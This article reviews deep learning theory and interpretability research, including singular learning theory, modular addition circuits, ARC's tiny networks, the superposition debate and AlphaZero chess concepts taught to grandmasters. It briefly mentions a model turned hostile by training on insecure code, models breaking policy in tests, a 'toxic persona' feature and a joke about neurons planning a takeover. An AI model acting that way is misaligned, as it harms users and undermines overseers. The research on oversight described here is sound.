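Models that handle different kinds of data also have similarities. One way to find them is to compare which things each network represents as similar. Suppose a vision model's internal activity for a photograph of a wolf is most like its activity for a dog and a fox, and a language model's activity for the word "wolf" is most like its activity for "dog" and "fox". The two models then share neighbours, although one was trained only on pictures and the other only on text. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that as language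 models get better, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models.

A likely reason is that both learn from data about the same world. If so, a theory could ignore many details of a network's design and concentrate on the structure of the data. But the paper cites work from 2026 showing that the apparent convergence changes a great deal depending on how researchers measure similarity, and it lists the choice of measure as an open problem. Convergence would also be least helpful for predicting behavior that varies widely between models, as policy-breaking did in Blandfort and Pawar's tests.

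### What the theory would leave out

The proposed theory would describe coarse averages. Simon and colleagues think a theory of every detail would be no more useful than a map as large as the world. They prefer accurate predictions for the average case to guarantees for the worst case, and they expect the theory to fail for some small or specially constructed networks. Worden's objection therefore still applies to rare but dangerous answers.

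The paper also compares learning mechanics to physics, the reverse-engineering of trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. The researchers place this psychology farthest from their own work. They argue that all three are necessary and that a better physics will help the other two. Even a complete learning mechanics might therefore not have predicted the finding by Betley's team that training on insecure code made a model hostile.

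*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic about connecting these levels. Engineers can design a computer's software without thinking about its transistors, because each level of the machine behaves predictably in its own terms. The paper argues that deep learning resists being described in layers like this, and that networks learn features people can't readily interpret. It also observes that the success of making models larger has reduced the need for explanations. The similarities between networks give some reason to hope for simpler descriptions at a higher level, but none of the five lines of evidence yet connects how the weights change during training to a model's goals.

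### Objections and replies

Researchers have sought a theory of neural networks for decades, and sceptics ask why anyone should expect one now. Much of the older work tried to prove that a network's error on new data would be close to its error on the training data. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on this history, describes attempts from around 2015 to show that trained networks are simple by some measure, such as the size of their weights.

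In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks fitted the labels, although there was no pattern to learn. Since the same networks could fit real labels or noise, their capacity alone could not explain why they do well on real pictures. Over the next two years many people abandoned the subject.

Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning became successful in practice only recently, and that some of the phenomena a theory should explain appeared only as models grew. Theorists can now test ideas quickly by experiment, and physicists and neuroscientists have joined them. Most major sciences also took several decades to develop. These are good reasons not to treat the earlier failures as final, but they are not evidence that a theory is coming.

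A second worry is the gap between the networks that theorists can solve and a large language model. The researchers agree that closing it will be "a heavy lift" and take a long time. In the meantime, they expect useful theories of the parts, such as rules for scaling up settings or methods for tracing which training examples influenced an output. *Position* (2026) also notes that theorists often rely on simplified models and limits far removed from leading systems, but it doesn't conclude that they should stop. Laws in other sciences also hold only in limited circumstances, and scientists often gain understanding by going back and forth between simple models and experiments.

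*Quick Paper Review*, a critical online response, accepts that some theory will probably emerge but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that theorists have so far mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. μP is the main exception, and the reviewer thinks researchers could have found such rules by experiment or with much simpler models. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models. The reviewer also objects to the proposal's title, arguing that learning mechanics would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole because it would not reveal the algorithm inside any particular network or let anyone audit it.

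Days later the same writer published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after reading more of the work on infinite width and depth and finding parts of it much more interesting than expected. This softens the earlier verdict on the quality of the research, but the point about its scope still seems right, and the researchers largely concede it in their own comparison with physics and psychology.

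Other critics say that a theory of data is missing. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues that since such sophisticated theories of training explain so little about leading models, the important complexity probably lies in the training data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows a principled way to derive that from the three tasks' loss functions alone. Developers need such a measure of similarity to predict whether training a model on insecure code will affect its advice about marriage.

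Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. The reviewer makes a similar point to the commenter, that the learner must matter too because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Cagnetta's team combined both kinds of theory to derive a scaling exponent.

But a general theory of data seems far off. *thoughts on learning mechanics* finds none of the existing ideas satisfying, though it considers the "single-index model" the closest. In this model, the right answer depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a nonlinear function. For example, a house's price might depend in this way on one combination of its size, age and location. Theorists can calculate how hard such a combination is to discover, but ordinary prose doesn't seem that simple.

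The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people will need a readable theory to oversee AI. The reviewer considers this their weakest answer, mainly because of doubts about how useful the theory is today. The need for oversight is a reason to want a readable theory, but it doesn't make one more likely to exist. The prediction that people and AI will work together fits METR's findings at Anthropic, but the speed-up there suggests that this collaboration could be short.

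### Singular learning theory

Some researchers are taking another route to the same goal. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe set out in 2009, does not begin by following the weights step by step. It asks which regions of the space of possible weights explain the data best, and how much room each region offers. With n training examples, each region gets a score, and a lower score is better:

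F ≈ nL + λ·ln n

L is the average loss in the region, and λ measures the region's complexity. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be much smaller, because many settings of the weights produce the same output. For instance, if a network's output is a·b·x, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. A network with billions of weights can therefore have a small λ, which helps explain how it can learn general patterns even when it has enough capacity to memorise noise.

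The formula also shows how a learner can switch suddenly from one solution to another. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.48 and a λ of 25.

| Training examples | Score of the simple solution | Score of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 535 | 653 |
| 9,000 | 4,546 | 4,548 |
| 10,000 | 5,046 | 5,030 |

Each point of difference makes the better solution about 2.7 times as probable. With 9,000 examples, the simple solution is about eight times as probable as the complex one, but with 10,000, the complex solution is about seven million times as probable as the simple one. Researchers who use this theory describe training as a series of such transitions, which could explain why some skills appear abruptly.

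Simon and colleagues see these researchers as allies with different tools and would like the two groups to share methods. The formula describes an ideal learner that considers all possible settings of the weights at once, but real training by gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach the region with the best score. Researchers also usually estimate λ from a network they have already trained, so they can explain a past transition more easily than they can predict when the next one will come.

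## Taking networks apart, from modular addition to large language models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start from a finished network, rather than from the rules of training as the theories in the previous section do. They try to work out what the network's parts do and what algorithm they carry out together. Anyone who knew the algorithm could use it to predict the network's output for an input nobody has tried. Researchers have come closest to this with a very small network that adds.

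### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 7, the number after 6 is 0, so 5 + 4 is 2. Their main network used the prime modulus 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

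During training the network had come to place the numbers around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk/P

P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. A full turn leads back to the same place, just as the count returns to 0 when it reaches P. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

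cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

Adding 5 and 4 with a modulus of 7 and k = 1 means adding their angles, 257.1 degrees and 205.7 degrees. The total is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2. The table gives the scores for this frequency, for k = 2, and for the two frequencies together.

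| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answers, and with two it scores 1.60 higher. With a modulus of 113 and a single frequency, the next-best answers would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. The trained networks used between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

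Nanda's team found these waves in the network's weights and in its internal activity. They also ran ablations, which remove part of a computation to see what depends on it. As the account predicted, removing the few important frequencies spoiled the answers, and removing the others did little harm.

Predicting correct sums would have shown little, because anyone can do that without opening the network. The account also explained grokking, in which the network first memorised its examples and did badly on other sums, then much later abruptly improved on those other sums. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track the circular mechanism and the memorised answers separately. They found that the mechanism grew gradually and that the network then shed what it had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, notes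 that the parts responsible for the jump were in place before it happened. Someone tracking those parts could have anticipated the improvement while test scores were still poor, but the team could define the necessary measures only after taking apart a network that had already learned.

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and others found that similar networks trained with different settings can solve the same problem with a different algorithm. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two numbers' positions on the circle to get their midpoint. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. With a modulus of 7, for example, the midpoints for 5 + 4, 6 + 3 and 0 + 2 all lie on one line. If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre,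 where all the lines meet, and the scores separate the answers less clearly. Both kinds of network can do the sums, so researchers cannot tell which algorithm a network uses from good results on an arithmetic test.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that such variants carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines why training finds this kind of solution. For two-layer networks, it attributes the waves to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which luck in the random starting weights gives some frequencies an advantage. This is close to what a predictive theory should do, because it starts from the training recipe and arrives at the algorithm. But the theorists already knew which algorithm to expect, and the task is simple enough to state in one line.

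### Tiny networks that resist explanation

Modular addition was a fortunate choice of task because mathematicians have understood rotations for centuries. Networks with far fewer weights can be harder to explain. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks that have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 8, 5, the answer is the third position.

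The smallest of these that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂. ARC's researchers understood it well enough to build a perfect version by hand, which computes two internal values:

u = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

v = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

It gives the first position a score of u − v and the second a score of v − u. If the numbers are 2 and 5, then u is 3 and v is 0, so the scores are 3 and −3. The first position has the higher score, which is correct because 2 is the second-largest of the two numbers.

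The trained network does almost the same thing, but for some inputs it weights the two numbers differently, by about one part in 2,048. It therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are nearly equal. ARC used this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured.

ARC uses "explanation" to mean a calculation like this, which uses the network's weights to estimate how well it performs, without running it on examples. ARC judges such an estimate against random testing. If a network is right 95 per cent of the time, a test on 10,000 random lists will typically measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good explanation should come at least as close for the same amount of computing. On the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations did as well as tens of thousands of tests.

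| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the smallest network, the researchers could check every case separately. The number of cases grows exponentially as a network takes more steps, so for the 432-parameter network they looked for meaningful parts instead. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the latest, and others compute the largest number with a different recent entry left out.

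These values are useful for the task. In the list 3, 8, 5, the largest number left is 8 after removing the 3, 5 after removing the 8, and 8 after removing the 5. The smallest of these, 5, is the second-largest number in the list. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time.

But most of the trained network's neurons do not correspond to any of the 22 in the hand-built network. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected, and the researchers' descriptions of the others are approximate, with larger errors for more complicated neurons. So ARC has a good method for the task and formulas for nearly a third of the neurons, but it still cannot derive the 95.3 per cent figure.

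ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if someone could match random testing on most of its larger networks. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, ARC's Jacob Hilton still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully. Language models can easily do the same tasks, so ARC thinks anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely will need to understand these networks first.

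### Superposition

Researchers who study large networks have had to accept less complete explanations. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks. They proposed studying individual neurons and circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons that do a job together. For example, a neuron that detects cars might combine signals from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels.

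Some neurons did not fit this picture because they responded to things that seemed unrelated. The best-known, neuron 4e:55 in Google's 2014 network InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers came to explain such neurons with superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them in overlapping patterns.

Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to represent cats, cars and bread. It can give each feature its own pattern of activity, here written as the activity of the first neuron and then the second:

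cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

bread = (−0.5, −0.87)

These patterns are like three arrows 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the activity points along that feature's arrow and setting negative results to zero. A picture of a cat gives readings of 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, so only the cat remains. If a cat and a car appear together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and both readings drop to 0.5. The system therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But a researcher who looked only at the first neuron would see its activity rise for cats and fall for both cars and bread, and might not understand why.

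*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasises that a neuron with several apparent meanings does not prove superposition, because a network with plenty of neurons could still spread each feature across several of them. A commenter on that essay suggests that the neuron may instead represent one concept that the researcher does not have. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see only a jumble of examples in the signal a model uses to track entropy.

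If superposition is common, researchers need a way to separate the overlapping features. From 2023, many used sparse autoencoders, with which OpenAI's team later found a "toxic persona" feature. Anthropic used them to find millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) describes how, when researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even where it was irrelevant. This showed that the feature influenced the answers. Anthropic acknowledged, though, that mapping the features did not explain all of the model's computations.

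*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the early excitement faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different maps of the same model. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. One labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, using the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods. *Methodological disaster zone*, by the Stanford researcher Chris Potts, makes a similar point about AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

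### Cammarata's new reading of old evidence

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence for superposition. In his view, neuron 4e:55 responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail. These cases are better evidence for the V shape than cats and cars are, because any new label would have had to fit cats and cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

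He calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. Anyone who saw only the first and last meanings might call the combination arbitrary. Superposition, by contrast, would combine unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time.

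Cammarata also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, he retrained InceptionV1 with one layer cut from 480 neurons to ten. If lack of space causes superposition, the ten neurons should have become a jumble, but he found that all ten were interpretable and covered broader categories. One had merged ten detectors for curves at different angles. This tests the theory directly, but only in one layer of an old image network, and related shapes such as curves may be easier to merge than the subjects a language model handles.

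His figures for language models attracted the most attention. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and more recent model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity, its "poles", separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

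The main uncertainty is what counts as a meaning, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to particular words. A neuron can have one main meaning and still have no description that passes such a test, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent probably reflects both real progress and a change in the standard. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, likewise warns against treating the step from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. The models also differ in that comparison.

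Independent work gives some support to studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. They used this to trace circuits without first training an autoencoder. Their result weakens the case for studying only combinations of neurons, though it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning.

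### Replies to the essay

Some readers called the essay a historic moment, while others thought it claimed too much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

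Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognisable main function. Hilton's number is a rough judgement of how much of the computation anyone understands, and researchers have no agreed unit for that. ARC's work on the 432-parameter network makes his low figure easier to understand, because by the standard of that work a good description of a neuron is only the start of an explanation.

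Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look to him like neurons with several meanings. This is a serious problem for the percentages because an imaginative person can link almost any two things, so a fair count needs a rule for rejecting loose links. One such rule would be to accept a label only if it predicts the neuron's response to examples that the person who wrote it has not seen.

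Nanda also worries that neurons could be harmless alone but dangerous in combination. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Researchers could not inspect them all, so they would need to know which combinations matter.

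Cammarata makes some of these reservations himself. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, calls the language-model audit preliminary and says that a technical paper will follow. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He says it is highly speculative to think that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the company had discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, where some of the essay's most enthusiastic readers work.

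### From labelled parts to predictions

Even if Cammarata is right and researchers eventually label nearly every neuron in a language model, they would still need to know how the neurons work together. Imagine two models that each have one neuron for "this user wants a password" and another for "this user owns the account". The first model reveals the password only when both neurons fire, and the second reveals it when either one fires. Only the second model would give the password to a stranger who asks for it, even though the neurons have the same labels in both models.

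Researchers can read the connections between neurons from the weights. But each neuron receives signals from thousands of others, and a short label does not specify how strongly a neuron fires in a particular case. Many small errors in the descriptions can add up, as they did in ARC's 432-parameter network. A catalogue of neurons also leaves out attention, the mechanism that moves information between words in language models. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions a similar assumption behind the work on sparse autoencoders, that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

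Cammarata expects a network to get easier to understand as researchers work out more of it, as with a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each solved part limits what the neighbouring parts can be. On this view, understanding the whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller mechanisms. This is plausible, and larger models may help because he finds that their neurons have narrower meanings. But a crossword has known clues and a checkable solution, whereas several sets of labels might fit a network's neurons about equally well.

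Knowing some of the parts already allows limited predictions. Researchers who strengthened the Golden Gate feature could expect the model to talk more about the bridge. In modular addition, researchers could predict much more because they knew both the parts and the rule that combines them. To test the labels in a language model, one could give people the labels and connections for a set of neurons and ask them to predict the model's answers to new prompts. If they did no better than people without the labels, or than a statistical predictor like Zhou and colleagues' random forest, the labels would not yet explain the behaviour. Cammarata's percentages don't test this, because they measure how many neurons make sense to people.

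Predictions from a model's internal mechanisms would be most valuable for rare failures, which random tests usually miss. ARC could tell from the weights of the 10-parameter network which inputs would cause mistakes, and roughly how often. It lists estimating very small probabilities as one of the main intended uses of its methods, which need not produce an explanation that a person can read.

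## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

Interpretability researchers usually describe the parts of a network in terms people already have, such as "cat face" or "V shape". That may not work for a system that is better than any person at its task, because some of what it has learned may have no name. In 2018 Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed that popular methods of interpreting networks did not explain how the networks worked. She then stopped trying to describe whole networks and set out to teach people at least part of what the networks had learned, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on her work.

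Kim borrowed the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a "zone of proximal development", meaning what a learner can do with help but not alone. The world's best human experts are the people most likely to be able to learn knowledge that only a superhuman system has. Chess has both such experts and programs that easily beat them. Kim and her co-authors chose AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. They released a preprint in October 2023, and the journal *PNAS* published the final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

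### Finding a concept as a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The team began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, so it should score about 61 per cent against the other. These positions therefore probably involved things AlphaZero had learned late in training.

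From each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. The team recorded the network's internal activity at every step of both kinds of line, then looked for a direction v that separates them:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the activity in the preferred line and z⁻ the activity in a worse one. Suppose the network had only three internal numbers. Over two steps, they are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 4) in the preferred line, and (4, 1, 3) and then (1, 2, 2) in the worse line. Only the second number is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so v would be (0, 1, 0). A real layer has up to 16,384 numbers, and the team looked for directions that use as few of them as possible. The team reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

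Schut's team searched for AlphaZero's concepts without naming them first. In this study, a concept is just a direction in the network's activity that accounts for AlphaZero's preference for one plan over another. The team illustrates it with other positions where the same direction separates the good plan from the bad. The persona vectors described earlier are also directions in a network's activity, but those researchers started with a named trait and then looked for its direction.

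### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most of these directions were useless for teaching. Some applied to only one position, and others represented ideas that chess players already have. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had read many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although AlphaZero learned without human games.

The team first tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker player. The pupil was a version of AlphaZero from earlier in training that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. The team trained the pupil on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. For the concepts that passed, 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples improved the pupil as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps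 of ordinary self-play would have.

A second pupil studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less, so the gain did not come merely from copying a stronger player. But the pupil that studied a concept also improved more than the second pupil on random positions, so part of what it learned must have been more general than the concept.

The team then checked whether each remaining concept was new to people. It ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activity varied in each set. A concept counted as new if AlphaZero's directions could reproduce it more accurately than the human ones:

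novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

Suppose activity in human games varies only in the first two of three numbers, and activity in AlphaZero's games only in the first and third. The human directions cannot produce the concept (1, 0, 2). Their closest approximation is (1, 0, 0), with a squared error of 4, whereas AlphaZero's directions reproduce the concept exactly. The team kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions approximated it better than the human ones did, regardless of how many directions were used. This removed 27 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original ones.

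This is a reasonable test of whether a pattern is missing from grandmasters' games, but a grandmaster may know an idea and rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that almost any complex chess idea is related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage. They hope to find new ways to combine these ideas and new situations in which to use them.

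### A bishop move that seems to waste time

In one puzzle, White has to bring out a bishop early in the game. The grandmaster who saw it put the bishop on e3, a natural move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5, further up the same diagonal. Black can then attack the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it, so White seems only to have made Black move a pawn.

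That pawn matters a few moves later, when White lets Black capture the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. On the usual scale, White gives up nine points for six, then continues developing pieces instead of winning the material back at once. White has the better position because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2, and in one continuation White later offers the pawn in front of its own king. This plan risks material and the king's safety, which chess players learn to guard, but it gives White more space and opens the position when Black is badly placed for it.

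Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving piece placement. That description would fit much good chess, and they concede it is not clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also measured how the new concept relates to ones people have already labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player couldn't tell from these links when to provoke a pawn move or give up a queen.

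### What the four grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters who took part all hold or have held a world championship title. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without a name or explanation for any concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

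| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters got better at finding the move AlphaZero would play, so they could better predict its choices in unfamiliar positions without running it. They still missed more than half of the moves afterwards.

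Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it. The differences between the players mean less, because people who start with an unusually low score tend to gain more on a second test, whatever happens in between.

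The more serious weakness is that the study had no control group. Each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, and nobody took the second test without first seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The players may have learned only to distrust natural moves and look for strange ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think it less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, much as they did with the second pupil network. They call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study.

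Outsiders can't settle the question from the published data, because the team withheld each player's answers for privacy and DeepMind does not share AlphaZero's code. But the puzzles are public, and Lc0, an open-source program built on the same design, plays at the highest level of computer chess. Another group could use them to run a similar experiment with a control.

### Better moves and partial reasons

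The players' comments show they were doing more than copying. One explained that the queen move to d2 keeps a black knight out of e4, protects a pawn and prepares the later pawn sacrifice, which the player called "not natural". These are good reasons for the move in that position, but they don't give a rule for recognising other positions where a similar plan would work. The same player went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two, although the researchers could describe the concept only loosely.

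Counting right and wrong answers also misses some of what the players understood. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. They had seen the idea but misjudged its value. In another example position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Most chess players would capture on h5 to continue the attack.

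Schut and colleagues suspect people decide too early which ideas are relevant to a position. AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. It also plays for the best result against perfect replies, while a person may choose a weaker plan that a tired opponent will find hard to meet. Some of the grandmasters' "wrong" moves may therefore have been sensible against a human opponent.

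Go players report a similar gap between skill and explanation. *Article* (towforce, 2026), a post on a computer chess forum, quotes an *MIT Technology Review* report in which a leading Go professional, who does not understand all of the AI's moves, says that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than developing an intuition. People have always learned much of chess and Go this way, and players with good intuition win games, but intuition is hard to check or to explain to others.

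The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time, and more might have produced better explanations. They also could not try their own moves against AlphaZero to see what was wrong with them, which Schut and colleagues suggest allowing in future. A player who could remove the pawn from h6 and watch the queen sacrifice fail would have a much better chance of working out why it succeeds in the original position.

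Even then, teaching would pass on only part of AlphaZero's strength, because some of it comes from examining far more continuations than a person can. The team did not try to teach this kind of search. They also chose concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people would be unable to learn.

### From chess to physics

Chess is a nearly ideal subject for this kind of teaching because games have clear results, a strong program can mark any number of puzzles, and centuries of recorded games show what people already know. In an excerpt from her book *The Prediction Revolution*, which *MIT Technology Review* published on 30 November 2026, the journalist Grace Huckins asks whether the method would work in science. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports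 that she finds no obvious scientific equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would also probably be dissatisfied with a method they could use but not fully explain to colleagues.

Some fields, such as chemistry, are closer to chess than others. Chemists could study a network's predictions for a few dozen reactions, then predict the results of new ones and check their answers in a laboratory. If their predictions improved, they would have learned something useful, but they might be no more able than the grandmasters to state it as a general principle. According to the publisher's description of Huckins's *The Prediction Revolution* (2026) on NetGalley, scientists already use AI predictions they cannot explain to design possible drugs and to help paralysed people speak again. A correct prediction may be enough for those purposes.

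Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, thinks this kind of learning is not enough for physics. He expects computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the whole aim of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he does not think it is inevitable, since tools that may themselves use AI could break such solutions into pieces people can manage.

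Krenn's proposal depends on how the pieces of a machine's solution fit together. A simple rule combined the parts of the networks that learned modular addition, but in ARC's 432-parameter network, formulas for some of the neurons did not explain the whole network. A physicist might likewise understand every piece of a machine's solution without seeing why the whole works, as already happens to mathematicians with some machine-found proofs.

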